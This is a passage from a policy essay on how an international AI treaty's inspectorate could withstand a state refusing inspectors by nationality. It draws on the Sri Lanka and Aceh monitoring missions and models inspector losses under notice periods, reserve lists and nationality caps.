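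The chemical weapons inspectorate may already have better evidence in its files, because China must reply to each list of inspectors it proposes. If China began refusing Dutch or Japanese inspectors after their countries imposed chip export controls in 2023, such controls would likely trigger refusals under an AI treaty too. If it did not, chip controls probably matter less than the EU's terrorist listing of the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka, though China may have less reason to refuse inspectors at chemical plants, which hold fewer secrets about AI.

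### Who could replace the refused inspectors

Norway could not fill its vacancies in Sri Lanka, largely because the work was dangerous. Inspecting a data centre would not be dangerous, but AI inspectors would still be scarce, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them work for the companies under inspection.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They started from the contributor lists of six models or model families, which name 2,708 people. Three American developers account for 2,164 of the names and three Chinese developers for 544. These counts are by employer, and many of the people must be citizens of third countries. But if each side also refused anyone who had worked for the other's companies, few people with experience of training the largest models would be left.

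The supply of potential inspectors is much larger for hardware. The same paper counts 896,000 employees at ten large chip companies, 438,000 of them at firms based in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Most of these employees are not chip specialists, so the number is an upper limit. Some of the places with many chip workers are also ones whose inspectors might be rejected. The Dutch know more than anyone about the machines that print advanced chips, which inspectors would have to monitor under the draft, but export controls might disqualify Dutch inspectors. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would be unlikely to accept inspectors sent by Taiwan.

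Governments have also been training their own specialists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. In 2024 its members were the EU's AI Office and institutes in ten countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. Nine of the ten countries are the United States and its treaty allies. If China refused those nine as a group, an agency that recruited only from this network would have few specialists left except Singapore's. Brazil, India, Switzerland or the Gulf states might supply others, but they would need training first.

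The number of inspectors a treaty needs depends on the technology available for verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Conversely, as chips become able to report their own location and use securely, fewer people should have to visit them. A treaty signed soon would therefore need the most inspectors at the start, before many had been trained.

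No one knows how long it would take to replace 40 AI inspectors, but a few governments could find out fairly cheaply. They could list the inspectors' tasks, recruit a trial group from states that neither power is likely to refuse, and measure how long it takes to vet the recruits and train them to an agreed standard.

### What refusing would cost

The two ceasefires suggest opposite answers to whether a party loses anything by refusing monitors. Either side in Sri Lanka could leave the truce at short notice, and by 2006 neither had much to lose if monitoring suffered. The Tigers lost little by their demand except some goodwill abroad. In Aceh each side was waiting for something from the other. If GAM had turned away the Finns who were cutting up its weapons, the government could have kept in the province the next quarter of the troops it was due to withdraw.

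A penalty for refusing inspectors deters a state less if the state can easily leave the treaty, but leaving the draft AI agreement would be very hard. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

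These terms are meant to keep states in the treaty, but they could also make rejecting inspectors more tempting. A government that had tired of inspections could not leave without losing its chips, so it might stay and turn away the most capable inspectors. A treaty with a penalty for leaving therefore also needs one for rejecting inspectors. The draft partly provides this by requiring owners to switch off chips whose use the inspectorate cannot verify.

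The risk of losing access to advanced chips could also deter most countries from rejecting inspectors by nationality. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that meet the inspection agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. France, for example, would lose access to those chips whenever its refusals left the agency unable to certify it. The United States and China are harder to influence, because each has a veto over the technical body and China increasingly makes its own chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

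The United States and China would have to deter each other from refusing inspectors. If China refused American inspectors, the United States could refuse Chinese ones the same day. Neither side in Sri Lanka could retaliate this way, because a single mission monitored both and the government gained nothing by sending monitors home too. The threat works only while each power wants to inspect the other's data centres. If both lost interest, they could keep refusing each other's inspectors until inspections stopped, and each could blame the other.

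Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach in which the two countries test ways of verifying chip use before the full limits apply. That test period would provide the best evidence of how far the two cases apply to AI inspections. If one country refused some inspectors during the tests and the other carried on as before, both would learn that a country could refuse inspectors without consequences.

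### Sixty inspectors, forty refused

An invented example shows how much the choice of safeguard might matter. Suppose that 60 inspectors work in China, and China gives d months' notice that it will refuse N = 40 of them because of their nationality. The inspectorate starts hiring on the day it receives the notice, and replacements arrive at a steady rate over T = 6 months, the time Norway asked for in 2006.

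After t months, Nt/T replacements have arrived and N(1 − t/T) are still missing. This does no harm until month d, because the refused inspectors are still at work. When they leave, N(T − d)/T posts fall vacant, and the number of vacancies then shrinks steadily to zero over the remaining T − d months. On a graph the vacancies form a triangle, so the total loss is half its base times its height:

Loss = ½ × (T − d) × N(T − d)/T = N(T − d)²/(2T)

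With one month's notice, the team loses 40 × 25/12, or about 83, of the 360 inspector-months that a full team would have worked in that half-year. With two months' notice it loses about 53, and with six months' notice it loses none.

Besides a notice period, the treaty could require a reserve list of, say, 20 people whom China has already approved and who can start the day the others leave. Or it could cap any one bloc of states at a third of the team, so that a refusal aimed at one bloc removes 20 people instead of 40. The table gives the loss in inspector-months, assuming in every case that the people still to be hired arrive evenly over six months.

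| Safeguard | One month's notice | Two months' notice | Six months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only, 40 refused | 83 | 53 | 0 |
| Reserve list of 20, 40 refused | 42 | 27 | 0 |
| Cap of 20 per bloc, one bloc refused | 42 | 27 | 0 |
| Cap of 20 per bloc, two blocs refused | 83 | 53 | 0 |
| Cap and reserve list, one bloc refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap and reserve list, two blocs refused | 42 | 27 | 0 |

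A notice period is easy to write into a treaty, and its early months help most. The first month saves 37 inspector-months compared with immediate removal, the second saves another 30, and the sixth only 3. But a host that suspected inspectors of spying would have to keep admitting them until the notice ran out, so neither power is likely to agree to six months. Notice also helps only if the host honours it, and the Tigers ignored their duty to protect every monitor.

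A reserve list relies less on the host's good behaviour during a dispute, because the host has already approved the people on it. The host could still withdraw its approval or delay their visas, but it would then be breaking a second promise. The drawback is the cost of training 20 people and keeping them up to date in case they are needed. They should also come from several blocs, because a host that refuses inspectors from one bloc will refuse replacements from the same bloc.

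In the simple case, the cap serves the same purpose as the reserve list, but it can fail when states group themselves in ways the drafters did not expect. Japan and the Netherlands belong to no common union, yet chip controls could put them in the same position towards China, and a cap on EU nationals would not cover both countries. A cap could also keep good inspectors out every year to guard against a refusal that might never come. The mission in Aceh had mixed teams but no such cap, so a refusal of all monitors from EU states would still have crippled it.

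The figures in the table assume that replacements arrive within six months. If hiring and vetting took a year, one month's notice would mean losing about 202 inspector-months, and six months' notice would still mean losing 60. In Sri Lanka, most replacements never came. The Tigers gave about 2.4 months' notice for 37 monitors, so the formula predicts a loss of about 40 monitor-months. But the mission planned for 27 fewer people from September 2006, and if it stayed at that size until January 2008, it lost more than 400 monitor-months.

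This favours a reserve list over a longer notice period, because the people on the list have already been found. It also favours hiring before anyone objects. Norway had eight months' warning of the EU listing and used little of it to widen the mission. The MATCH Act would give a similar warning. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. If an inspectorate began recruiting on the day the law passed, and China objected five months later with one month's notice, the 40 replacements would be ready on the day the others had to leave.
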